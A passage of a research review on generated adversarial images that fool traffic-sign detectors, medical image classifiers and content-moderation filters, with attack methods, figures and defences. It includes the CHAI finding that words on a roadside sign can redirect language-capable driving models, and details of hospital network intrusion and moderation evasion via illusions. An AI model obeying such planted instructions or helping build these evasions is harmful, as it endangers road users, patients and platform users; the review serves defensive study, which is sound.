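| Shape | Square | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | Blue | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | "Hello" | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | Checkerboard | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | All of the above | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

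The best-known result is for changed text. Detectors found a stop sign in 88% of the DeepFloyd IF images, while 93% of participants did not see one. However, the two figures cover different sets of images. The 88% is an average over all 50 images and five detectors, whereas participants saw only three images per prompt, which Sato and colleagues had picked from those that fooled at least one detector. The share of images in which a detector finds a stop sign but people do not is therefore unknown.

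Participants also said they saw a stop sign in only 65% of the real photographs of one, which may be due to the question's wording. They were asked whether there was a "real" stop sign in the image, according to *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reused the question. Someone who took a red octagon reading "hello" for a joke stop sign could honestly answer no. People said yes to the altered signs only about a ninth as often as to real ones, so the difference is large, but 93% probably overstates how many would fail to connect the altered signs with a stop sign.

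The choice of detectors may also have helped the attack. All five were trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 object labels, of which "stop sign" is the only road sign. Of the images with all four changes, ordinary classifiers, which have to choose some label, labeled at least 47% as stop signs, while the detectors labeled 6% to 32% that way. Sato and colleagues suspect that the models respond to features that mean nothing to people. When they trained a classifier on images with most such features removed, the share it labeled as stop signs fell from 78% to 61%, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

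Ma and colleagues made their own NDD images and pasted them into photographs at random sizes and angles. On average, eight detectors found a stop sign in 15.3% of cases, or 45.8% if the image contained the word "STOP". In a survey of 121 people, 26% saw a real stop sign in the images without the word and 68% in those with it. Most people therefore also saw a stop sign in the more effective images. The test was not an exact replication because Ma and colleagues used prompts from their own attack.

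A sign classifier that reads the lettering could reject many of these images. Sato and colleagues tried a simple check for the word "stop" on DeepFloyd IF images. It caught 92% of those with changed text and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. When the attack changed another feature, the check caught as few as 40%, because a sign with the wrong color or shape, such as a blue square, still passes if it says "STOP".

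### Background, distance and light

The street scene around an adversarial image can affect whether a detector finds it. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted each of several images released by Sato and colleagues into a street photograph and, at the same size and position, onto a black background. The detector generally found fewer false stop signs in the street photographs. One image scored 0.80 in one scene and went undetected in another. Position mattered a great deal for small images and very little for large ones, so the background hinders the attack more when the car is still far away.

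When the text was changed and the position was random, the images fooled three detectors 40% to 50% of the time on average, depending on the scene. They fooled YOLOv10, the newest of the three, only 23% to 33% of the time. When all four features were changed, the average success rate was 5% to 10%.

MAGIC uses three language-model agents to try to overcome this. The first writes a prompt for the image generator, and the second chooses the picture's position and size in the scene. The third runs the detector, assesses how natural the result looks, and sends back suggestions for another attempt. This raised the average success rate to between 79% and 91%. In one scene, the first two agents alone achieved only 5%, so most of the gain came from using the detector's output to try again. The NDD images were not revised in this way. Xing and colleagues also printed a few images and photographed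 them at a bus stop and beside a road. These still fooled the detectors, but generally with lower scores.

DiffSign, the attack by Ma and colleagues, uses a detector's gradients to adjust the noise from which a diffusion model makes the picture. A second term in its loss keeps the picture close to a description such as a ghost painted on a sign, without the word "STOP". Generating one attack takes 27 minutes. The researchers filmed 60-centimetre posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The detector detected the false stop sign in 85% of frames in sunshine, 75% under cloud and 48% at night. For a false 5 km/h speed limit sign, the rate stayed above 96% in all three conditions. Distance strongly affected some detectors whose gradients had not been used in the attack. YOLOv4 detected the false stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres.

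DiffSign can make an adversarial stop sign from random noise, but it is much less effective at making a Chinese speed limit sign this way, because the diffusion model has learned little about such signs. In digital tests, the speed limit attack had a success rate of 14.6% when it started from noise and 82.5% when it started from a picture of the genuine sign, so the stronger version needs a source image.

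### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. That attack altered the design of existing signs. Sato and colleagues instead printed 11 NDD images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. For eight of the images, a stop sign appeared on the driver's display. The prompts included "spring green diamond shape stop sign" and, for two images from Google's Duet, "stop sign".

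Eight out of 11 prints is 73%, but with so few prints the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 94%. Calculating the interval this way treats the prints as a random sample, but Sato and colleagues had chosen them for their high detector scores. A plain green diamond from a drawing program would have been a good control, to show whether the car reacts to something the diffusion model adds or to almost any bright panel. Sato and colleagues found the prints less reliable at other distances and doubted that the prints posed an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

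Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past their posters ten times in each set-up, with the poster either ahead of the car or off to one side. The car's display showed a false "5 km/h" or "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. They did not test stop signs, partly because one of the cars does not recognise them. The speed limit posters probably started from a picture of the genuine sign, for the reason given above.

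Both studies counted an attack as successful if a sign appeared on a screen, and neither measured whether the car would brake. Success on one model is also weak evidence of success on another. Some published attacks work every time against a particular function of one commercial system, but across different systems they do much worse than the published results suggest.

### Tracking, maps and other sensors

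One likely reason for the uneven results is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. A single correct reading can therefore defeat an attempt to hide a real sign, while a false sign may need to be detected only once. Ma and colleagues moved each car away between runs to clear the stored locations.

By a rough calculation, the risk of accepting a false sign depends heavily on how many detections the system requires. At 50 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, or 22 frames at ten frames per second. If a false sign fools the detector in 15.3% of frames, the NDD rate in the retest, and frames are independent, a system that accepts a single detection would accept the sign about 97% of the time. A system that requires five detections in a row would accept it about 0.1% of the time. At DiffSign's average of 82.7% in the same test, the stricter system would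 still accept the sign about 96% of the time. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so long runs of detections are more likely than this calculation assumes, and the stricter rule is less effective. It also makes the system more likely to miss a real sign.

A map of known signs protects better against missed signs than against false ones. If the map shows a stop sign that the camera does not detect, the car can stop anyway, and at worst it stops for a sign that someone has removed. But the car cannot safely ignore a detected stop sign just because it is not on the map, since roadworks and new junctions bring new signs. A carmaker could program the car to slow gently for an unmapped sign and look for other evidence, such as a stop line or crossing traffic.

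Other sensors can check what an image is printed on, but not the image itself. LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, can distinguish a flat panel on a post from a picture on a pedestrian's shirt, but not a real sign from a poster on a post.

LiDAR software can also make mistakes on synthetic input. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* describes an attack on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a distance image as road, car, building and so on. A diffusion model makes each scan from noise and a plan of the scene's contents. Halfway through the denoising, the attack starts adding gradients that increase the network's errors. At a medium setting, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell by 46.8% for the network that supplied the gradients and by 40.1% for a second one. The scans were about as realistic, by the usual measure,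 as those made without the attack.

Both networks scored poorly on generated scans even before the attack, which lowered their scores from 9.2 and 18.9 out of 100 to about 4.9 and 11.3. The result for cars is easier to interpret, since the second network's overlap fell from 69% to 31%. The experiment was entirely digital. To use such a scan against a moving vehicle, an attacker would have to break into its data connection or reproduce the scan with real objects or laser pulses.

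### From recognition to braking

A planner decides how the car responds to what its detectors find. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection had no effect on a complete driving system. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and driving behaviour in a simulator. The car stopped for DiffSign in all ten runs but never for NDD images, with or without the word "STOP", or for an older attack that optimises individual pixels. With only ten runs, zero stops is still compatible with a true stopping rate of up to 31%.

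They attribute the difference mainly to range. The older attack worked only within about 15 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about a second. That left the planner too little time to respond once the detector registered a sign.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested size and duration separately in *Dynamic Deception*. They altered a picture of a red flower until a detector took it for a stop sign, then put it into a driving simulator. The picture made the car stop when it was on a signpost at the size of a normal sign. It failed in all ten runs when it was on one pedestrian's T-shirt, but worked when they enlarged the pedestrian. Splitting the picture between two people standing still also failed. When the two walked beside the slow-moving car and stayed in view, the car stopped in up to half of the runs. This attack started from a source image, but an image made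 without one would face the same limits.

Tests in which the car's reaction changes what it sees next are still rare in research on attacks, according to *AD²* (2026). The paper also suggests handing control to a simple backup mode as a safeguard when the software detects an attack.

### A false sign or a missed one

A false stop sign makes a car brake unexpectedly. The main danger is a rear-end collision, which is worst on a fast road. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could have the same effect. A missed stop sign can send the car into crossing traffic or pedestrians, and a side collision generally injures people more than a rear-end collision at the same speed. Either error causes a crash only if another road user is close enough to collide with the car, and even then the car may detect the crossing vehicle or the driver may override the braking.

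A missed sign is therefore usually worse when it happens, but a false sign is easier to arrange because the attacker can use a billboard or the back of a van and doesn't have to touch an official sign. A stolen stop sign would fool the car too, but human drivers would also obey it and someone would probably report it, whereas people ignore the generated image. To cause a missed sign, an attacker could cover a real stop sign with a bag. Replacing it with a generated image that people see as a stop sign but the classifier does not would attract less attention, since human drivers would go on stopping and have no reason to complain.

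There is little evidence that such a sign would work. The detectors missed 26% of the images that Stable Diffusion 2 made for the plain prompt "stop sign", and YOLOv5 missed half. But the user study did not include images from that generator, so some of them may not look like stop signs. An attacker would also have to defeat the car's map and its memory of earlier frames, which protect best against missed signs.

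### Driving without a sign classifier

There seem to be no published tests from 2026 of generated signs on production cars. Much of the newer work concerns research systems that turn camera images into driving decisions without a separate sign classifier. For example, the model in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) receives a camera image, a text description of the car's state and a navigation instruction, and returns a throttle value between 0 and 1, a steering value between −1 and 1, and an explanation in words.

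Such a system has no sign label for an attacker to change, so researchers have to measure an attack by how the car drives. Engineers also can't compare a label with a map or count labels over several frames unless they add a separate sign reader. It is also uncertain how strongly these models respond to camera images. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) degraded the images in several ways and found that the effect on driving depended on the kind of change and on the test. A model that responds only weakly to signs would be hard to fool with a false sign, but it might also miss real signs.

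*Off the Rails* (2026) reports simulated tests of printed patches against planners that generate a path directly from sensor data. On one recorded drive, the collision rate of two planners doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%, which could be a single extra collision in six. The patches never sent a car off the road or into the wrong lane on that drive, so the main danger was hitting something ahead. The results across all drives are stronger evidence. For the planner DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

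Models that understand language can also obey unofficial signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for instructions that would redirect such models when written on a sign in view. The attack worked better than earlier ones on simulated driving and drone tasks, and the researchers also tried it on a real robotic vehicle. The model can read the same words on the sign as a person would but treats them as a command, so checking that the car has read the sign correctly would not stop this attack.

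## Medical imaging

A synthetic scan that fools a medical image classifier once will keep fooling it, because hospitals take scans from standard positions with controlled exposure and the classifier receives a digital file. A false road sign, by contrast, has to fool a camera on a moving car in changing light. The difficulty for someone attacking a hospital is getting the synthetic scan into the system and making it pass as a particular patient's.

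### From the scanner to the clinician

A technician controls the scanner from a workstation, which sends the finished scan to the hospital's image archive, known as a PACS. The scan travels as a DICOM file, a standard format that combines the image with data such as the patient's identity and the scanner's settings. A second system tracks orders and reports. A classifier connected to the archive gives each scan a label, a score or a priority. A radiologist then opens the scan and writes a report, and the doctor who ordered the scan decides on treatment.

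In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the first part of this route at a hospital that had agreed to a trial break-in. They waited one night until the cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to install a small computer between a CT scanner and the archive. The computer intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, sent unencrypted over the network, and within ten minutes had collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. The archive software's supplier said its hospitals did not usually encrypt this traffic. An online search found 842 archives exposed to the internet, though that count is more than seven years old.

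### Who could insert an image

Several routes require no break-in, because the attacker is the person who is supposed to supply the image.

| Attacker | Aim | How the image gets in | Break-in needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or claimant | Insurance or disability payment | Hands over a disc or file | No |
| Clinic | Payment for unnecessary procedures | Submits images to the insurer | No |
| Drug company or researcher | Successful trial or publication | Submits images as study data | No |
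| App user | A diagnosis to show to someone else | Uploads a photograph of skin or an eye | No |
| Saboteur or extortionist | Wrong or late treatment, or a ransom | Hospital network or archive | Yes, unless an insider helps |

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, expected insurers to start asking for a classifier's confirmation before paying for some treatments. They cite a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations, and point out that such a doctor could alter images to get past the insurer's classifier. They also describe how a drug company could alter chest scans so that a classifier reports that tumours have shrunk. Both attacks are hypothetical. Fake images in research are a more immediate problem. Li (2026) warns in *AI images are more convincing than ever* that they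 are already getting into journals.

Most of these frauds depend on a convincing forgery and don't need the classifier to make a mistake. If a claimant submits a synthetic X-ray of a broken wrist and the classifier reports a fracture, it has labelled the picture correctly, but the claimant has lied about whose wrist it shows. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* similarly distinguishes between a model that misreads a real scan and a scan that is itself synthetic. A source-free adversarial scan is synthetic, and the classifier also misreads it.

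A forged image that people and the classifier read the same way is usually more useful to a fraudster, because it also passes human review. An image that they read differently is useful mainly when a doctor who knows the patient would notice a change in the disease, or when the attacker wants the classifier's error to take effect before anyone looks at the image.

### Tampered scans and synthetic scans

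The best-known early attacks start from real scans. CT-GAN, developed by Mirsky and colleagues, adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. It cuts out a small cube of the scan, blanks the centre, and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A GAN trained on large nodules adds cancer, and another trained on tiny harmless ones removes it. Three radiologists, unaware of the tampering, each read 30 scans with added cancer and 30 with cancer removed. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings with added cancer and missed it in 81 of the 90 with cancer removed. A prize-winning screening model found cancer in all 30 scans with added cancer and missed it in 26 of the 30 with cancer removed. Most of the tampering still misled the radiologists after they learned of the attack.

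Finlayson and colleagues made small pixel changes to real images of eyes, chests and skin. With full access to the classifiers, they reduced accuracy to zero on all three tasks. When they used a surrogate of the same design, accuracy was 0.01% for eyes, 15.1% for chests and 37.9% for skin.

A hospital that suspects tampering can look for the original scan on the scanner's workstation or in a backup. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash, a short code computed from the file, so that staff can check whether anyone has changed the image. A fully synthetic scan has no original to compare it with, but to avoid suspicion it has to fit everything else the hospital knows about the patient.

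The patient's anatomy is the hardest part of a medical image for an attacker to match. X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Finlayson and colleagues proposed this check against fraudsters who submit someone else's scan, and noted that it would not stop small pixel changes, which leave the anatomy intact. A scan generated from text alone, like a stranger's scan, would not match the patient's anatomy. The check fails if the patient has no earlier images, and a genuine change, such as surgery, could cause a false alarm. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest searching past submissions for images of the same person, which would catch a clinic that kept reusing one patient's melanoma. An attacker with an image generator can avoid this by making a new lesion each time.

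An attacker can solve the anatomy problem by giving the generator a real X-ray of the patient, but then the attack uses a source image. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray this way. By some automatic measures, the edited image resembles the original about as closely as the patient's follow-up X-ray does.

A fake scan must also fit the patient's medical history and have plausible file data. A scan showing a large tumour looks odd if last month's scan was clear, and the file should name a scanner that the hospital owns and match an order in its records. General image generators produce ordinary picture files, so the attacker has to add the DICOM data. Someone inside the network could copy most of it from a genuine file. A CT scan is harder to fake than an X-ray because its hundreds of slices must be consistent with one another.

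A digital signature from the scanner would expose many forgeries without anyone having to judge the anatomy. The DICOM format supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen hospitals use them. A signature helps only if the classifier and the radiologist's viewer both check it, and it can't protect against an attacker who controls the device before it signs the image. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an eye doctor who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens, so that the camera records the altered image as an original. Photographs from patients' phones would need a separate signing system.

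### Whether radiologists notice

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set that included images generated by ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports an average of 70% on chest X-rays from RoentGen, a diffusion model built to generate them. More experienced radiologists were no more accurate.

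The radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 92% on both real and synthetic X-rays, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. Generated X-rays can therefore show a recognisable condition, which a source-free attack requires. Four AI models identified the ChatGPT images with accuracies from 57% to 85%. GPT-4o, which had made the images, was the most accurate. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

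Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, compared images made from text alone with images made from text and a real, healthy X-ray. Four radiologists judged 1,280 synthetic and 320 real X-rays one at a time. The table shows how many of the synthetic ones they recognised as synthetic.

| Generator | From text alone | From text and a real X-ray |
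|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |

Forgeries made without a source image were therefore easier to spot, though the radiologists still missed about 44% of them. They also called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic. If one X-ray in 1,000 were synthetic, radiologists with these error rates would wrongly flag about 135 real images for every synthetic one they caught. A hospital could not investigate that many patients, so radiologists' suspicion alone is a poor way to detect synthetic X-rays.

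Radiologists spotted more forgeries when they could compare them with a real image. In a test by Wang and colleagues, each radiologist looked again at forgeries they had missed, this time next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The test used only forgeries made from a real X-ray. The radiologists picked out the forgery in 79% of pairs when OpenAI's model had made it and 84% when Google's had. Allowing for lucky guesses, they noticed it in roughly 58% and 69% of pairs. The real X-ray came from a different person, so the test doesn't show how well a radiologist would do with the patient's own earlier scans, which would also reveal differences in anatomy.

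Evidence on CT and MRI is more limited. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* reports that two neuroradiologists were right 49% and 52% of the time when judging whether MRI images, half of which were synthetic, were real. But the synthetic images were converted from other MRI images, so they were not source-free. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) describes synthetic chest CT images that are realistic enough to train a classifier to find blood clots in the lungs, although the images' overall statistics still differ measurably from those of real scans.

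### Attacks on diagnostic classifiers

No published study seems to have tested the complete attack, in which someone generates a scan from noise, clinicians confirm what it shows, and a dedicated diagnostic classifier gets it wrong. The closest is *CoRPA* (2025), in which Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan reduced the written report for a real chest X-ray to a list of 17 possible findings, such as a mass or a nodule. They then changed some of the findings, wrote a new report from the altered list, and used Stable Diffusion to generate a matching X-ray. The attack needs neither gradients nor queries. Of the seven classifiers tested, those that had resisted conventional attacks did significantly worse on these images.

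*Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) notes that the generated X-ray does not keep the original patient's anatomy. A comparison with the patient's earlier scans could therefore reveal that it is fake. The correct label is also in doubt, because some changes stay within one disease but others introduce findings from a different one. If the new X-ray shows that other disease, the classifier is correct to report it.

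Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, but their attack starts from real X-rays. They add noise to an X-ray and rebuild it with a diffusion model, using the classifier's gradients to adjust the numerical encoding of the prompt. They measure the result by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.39 for a network that detects partial lung collapse, and from 0.83 to 0.49 for a version that covers many diseases.

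A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the single-disease test, but for only 73.8% in the test with many diseases. In the other 26.2% of that second test, the attack may have changed the visible disease, so the classifier's new answer was not necessarily wrong. Only one clinician took part, and Pal and colleagues report no results for X-rays rebuilt without the attack, which would show how much of the damage comes from the rebuilding. Adversarial training slightly raised the AUROC of another network under attack, from 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.80 on untouched X-rays.

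RoentMod points to a shortcut that an attacker could use without the model's gradients. When Cooke and colleagues added one disease to healthy X-rays, existing diagnostic models also gave higher scores for other diseases. In one model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of this increase was justified, because the edits often enlarged the heart too. If the rest is a true shortcut, an attacker could get a high score for one disease by generating a scan that clearly shows another. Training on the edited images reduced the effect.

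For apps that accept photographs, the nearest evidence comes from tests of general AI models. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, generated 80 clinical photographs and had physicians check them. Half showed signs of disease, and half showed mostly harmless lookalikes, such as pimples instead of chickenpox. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon described a nonexistent serious abnormality in 25% to 37.5% of the lookalikes. When a chest X-ray suggesting the disease accompanied the photograph, the rate rose to between 45% and 57.5%.

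The researchers chose difficult lookalikes but did not use the models' answers to guide the generator, so an attacker who tried several photographs and kept the best would probably succeed more often. They did not compare the results with those for real photographs, so the models might do just as badly on those. A classifier trained only on skin or eye images might also behave differently.

### When a clinician's review comes too late

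Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort chest X-rays by urgency. Sixty are waiting, and the only radiologist on duty reads ten an hour. One patient has a large pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung that can make it collapse. If the classifier recognises it, the X-ray goes to the front of the queue and the radiologist reads it within six minutes.

A saboteur with access to the archive replaces this X-ray with a synthetic one that also shows a large pneumothorax. The classifier labels the synthetic X-ray normal and it goes to the back of the queue, so the radiologist does not open it for six hours, or longer if urgent cases keep arriving. The radiologist makes the right diagnosis, but the patient may already have come to harm. Review comes in time only if someone reads the scan before the delay becomes dangerous, or if a bedside doctor notices that the patient is struggling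 to breathe and looks at the X-ray without waiting for the radiologist.

The opposite error, marking a healthy synthetic X-ray as urgent, is easier to correct because the radiologist dismisses the image within minutes. But 20 such images would take the radiologist two hours, and every patient behind them would wait that much longer. A rule that someone must read every scan within an hour would limit both kinds of delay, but with 60 scans waiting, the hospital would need six radiologists to meet it.

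A saboteur who can replace files could do more damage by inserting a healthy scan, which would mislead the radiologist as well as the classifier. But if the disease is left visible, an investigator could mistake the attack for an ordinary error, because the classifier would appear to have missed an obvious pneumothorax. The patient's next X-ray could reveal the attack, because the ribs and heart would not match those in the inserted scan.

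Some systems have no later review. In 2018, US regulators approved software that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said he is ready to replace radiologists with AI for some uses, according to JUCM. If a classifier wrongly clears a patient and no clinician reviews the image, the patient may not see a doctor until symptoms appear or the next screening is due.

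## Content moderation

Anyone can upload an image to an online platform, so an attacker doesn't need to break into a system or display an image by a road. Each upload also gives the attacker some feedback, because the platform either leaves the image up or removes it. Platforms generally compare an upload with fingerprints of known prohibited material, run classifiers on whatever doesn't match, and send doubtful cases to human reviewers.

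### Fingerprints, classifiers and reviewers

These fingerprints are hashes, short codes like those that could reveal tampering with a scan. An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. The program counts the bits that differ between two codes and reports a match if the count is below a set limit. If the limit is too low, the program misses cropped or recompressed copies, and if it is too high, unrelated pictures start to match.

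The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, keeps one such list. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the IWF added 317,101 images and videos that year. A match with such a list is strong evidence because a person has already judged the original.

A newly generated image has no original on any list of known images, so it can match an entry only by accident. Reviewers mostly see images that a classifier flags or a user reports, so if the classifier does not flag the image, the remaining safeguard is a user report. Members of a private group who want the material may never report it.

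Once a reviewer confirms that a generated image breaks the rules, the platform can add its fingerprint to a blocklist and block further copies. This works against a single propaganda picture that thousands of people share, but not against someone who posts a different picture each time. Watermarks and content credentials can help show that an image is synthetic, but they don't show whether it breaks the rules.

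### How much new material there is

In 2025, the IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse (*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, IWF, 2026). Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, reports that this was 14% more than the previous year. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Generated material is still a small share of what the IWF handles, and the counts cover only what its analysts found.

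Figures from the United States are much larger but harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where companies and the public report suspected abuse. NCMEC's page *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of those contained information anyone could act on. A later version of the page gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000".

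Even the lower figure is a poor measure of new images. About 145,000 of the reports concern people who used AI tools on existing abuse files, which fingerprinting can catch if the files are already known. Just over 7,000 concern people who generated or possessed synthetic material. In another 133,000, it is unclear how AI was used.

Companies rarely label the AI-generated files they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies labelled just over 11,000. The label matters because police need to know whether a picture shows a real child they should be looking for. Desmarais reports that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from photographs.

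*Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents, describes advertisements that passed Meta's automated review and reached over 29,000 users. The entry does not establish why the review failed. A classifier can miss a generated image because it looks unlike the training data, or because someone designed the image to avoid detection. More varied training data should help with unfamiliar images, but an attacker can test new images against the retrained classifier.

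### Images unlike the training data

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well safety classifiers handle generated images that nobody had optimised to fool them. The researchers searched a large web collection and a gallery of AI-generated pictures for 11 kinds of unsafe content, including hate, violence and sexual images. Three of them labelled the results, leaving 4,048 unsafe and 6,098 safe images. The team tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words.

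They scored each model by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged images that are unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe images that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | Training images | Type of content | F1, real images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | Sexual | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | Real | Sexual | 0.65 | 0.60 |
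| MultiHeaded | Generated | Sexual | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Q16 | Real | Violence | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | Violence | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Q16 | Real | Hate | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4V | Undisclosed | Hate | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | Undisclosed | All 11 types | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Classifiers trained on real images generally did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded, whose developers trained it only on generated images, did better on them for sexual and violent content. This suggests that much of the problem is unfamiliarity with the type of image. In a small controlled test, Qu and colleagues changed the style or layout of 17 real images but kept the content, and the classifiers' accuracy generally fell as the changes grew.

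The steep drop for hate may be partly due to how F1 is calculated. If hateful images are rarer in one set, precision and therefore F1 fall even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. The correct labels are also less certain than for road signs or digits. The three labellers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, so some of the images counted as errors are ones that people would also disagree about.

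Unfamiliar images also made the classifiers easier to fool deliberately. After tiny pixel changes made with the fast gradient sign method, Q16 still correctly labelled 50% of the real images it had originally got right, but only 31% of the generated ones. Most of the classifiers were already less confident about generated images, so smaller pixel changes were enough to change the label. Attacks using projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of all five conventional classifiers to almost zero on both real and generated images.

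As a defence, the researchers retrained an open vision-language model, LLaVA, on their labelled images to create PerspectiveVision. It averaged 0.836 on five outside datasets, about the same as GPT-4V's 0.830. On the only one of these datasets made up of generated images, it scored 0.675 and GPT-4V scored 0.577. At least 88% of its correct answers stayed correct under each pixel attack they tried. They did not test it against images generated specifically to fool it.

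### Hateful messages hidden in illusions

Some generated images are made to evade moderation. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied optical illusions in which an ordinary scene also forms a slur or a hate symbol. Extremists had already spread such images online. The researchers generated 1,860 images from 62 hateful messages and 30 scenes. Three of them checked every image and judged by majority vote that 1,571 (84.5%) contained the complete message.

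The labellers noticed the message immediately in 1,031 of these images. In the other 540, they found it only in a second round, when they viewed copies altered to imitate viewing from a distance. A human reviewer who glanced at those 540 would probably miss the message, particularly since the labellers knew which messages to look for.

The table shows the share of images that each model flagged, first when the message appeared openly and then when an illusion concealed it.

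| Model | Open slurs | Open symbols | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation service | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
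| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

Several of the commercial services also missed most of the open messages, so the illusion explains only part of their failure. The illusion's effect is clearest for GPT-4o, which flagged every open message but almost none of the hidden ones. It flagged only about 4% to 5% of the images even when people saw the hidden message immediately. With step-by-step reasoning, the best result among the nine vision-language models tested rose to only about 10%, achieved by the open model LLaVA-Next.

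Q16's lead may overstate how well it detects the illusions. *UnsafeBench* found that Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless images in the hate category. Q16 flagged 21% to 25% of the illusions, and it might have flagged most of those even if they had been harmless, although the two sets of images are quite different.

The models seem not to detect the hidden pattern at all. Qu and colleagues also made 260 illusions containing a single digit and asked the vision-language models what the images showed. The best model, Gemini 2, identified the digit 9.5% of the time. The researchers then found that CLIP, which many open moderation models use to process images, represented illusions of the same scene similarly whatever message they contained.

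Blurring the images and then evening out their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. A platform could run its classifier on both the original and a processed copy. However, these rates count only hateful images, so they don't show how many harmless uploads the processing would cause the models to flag.

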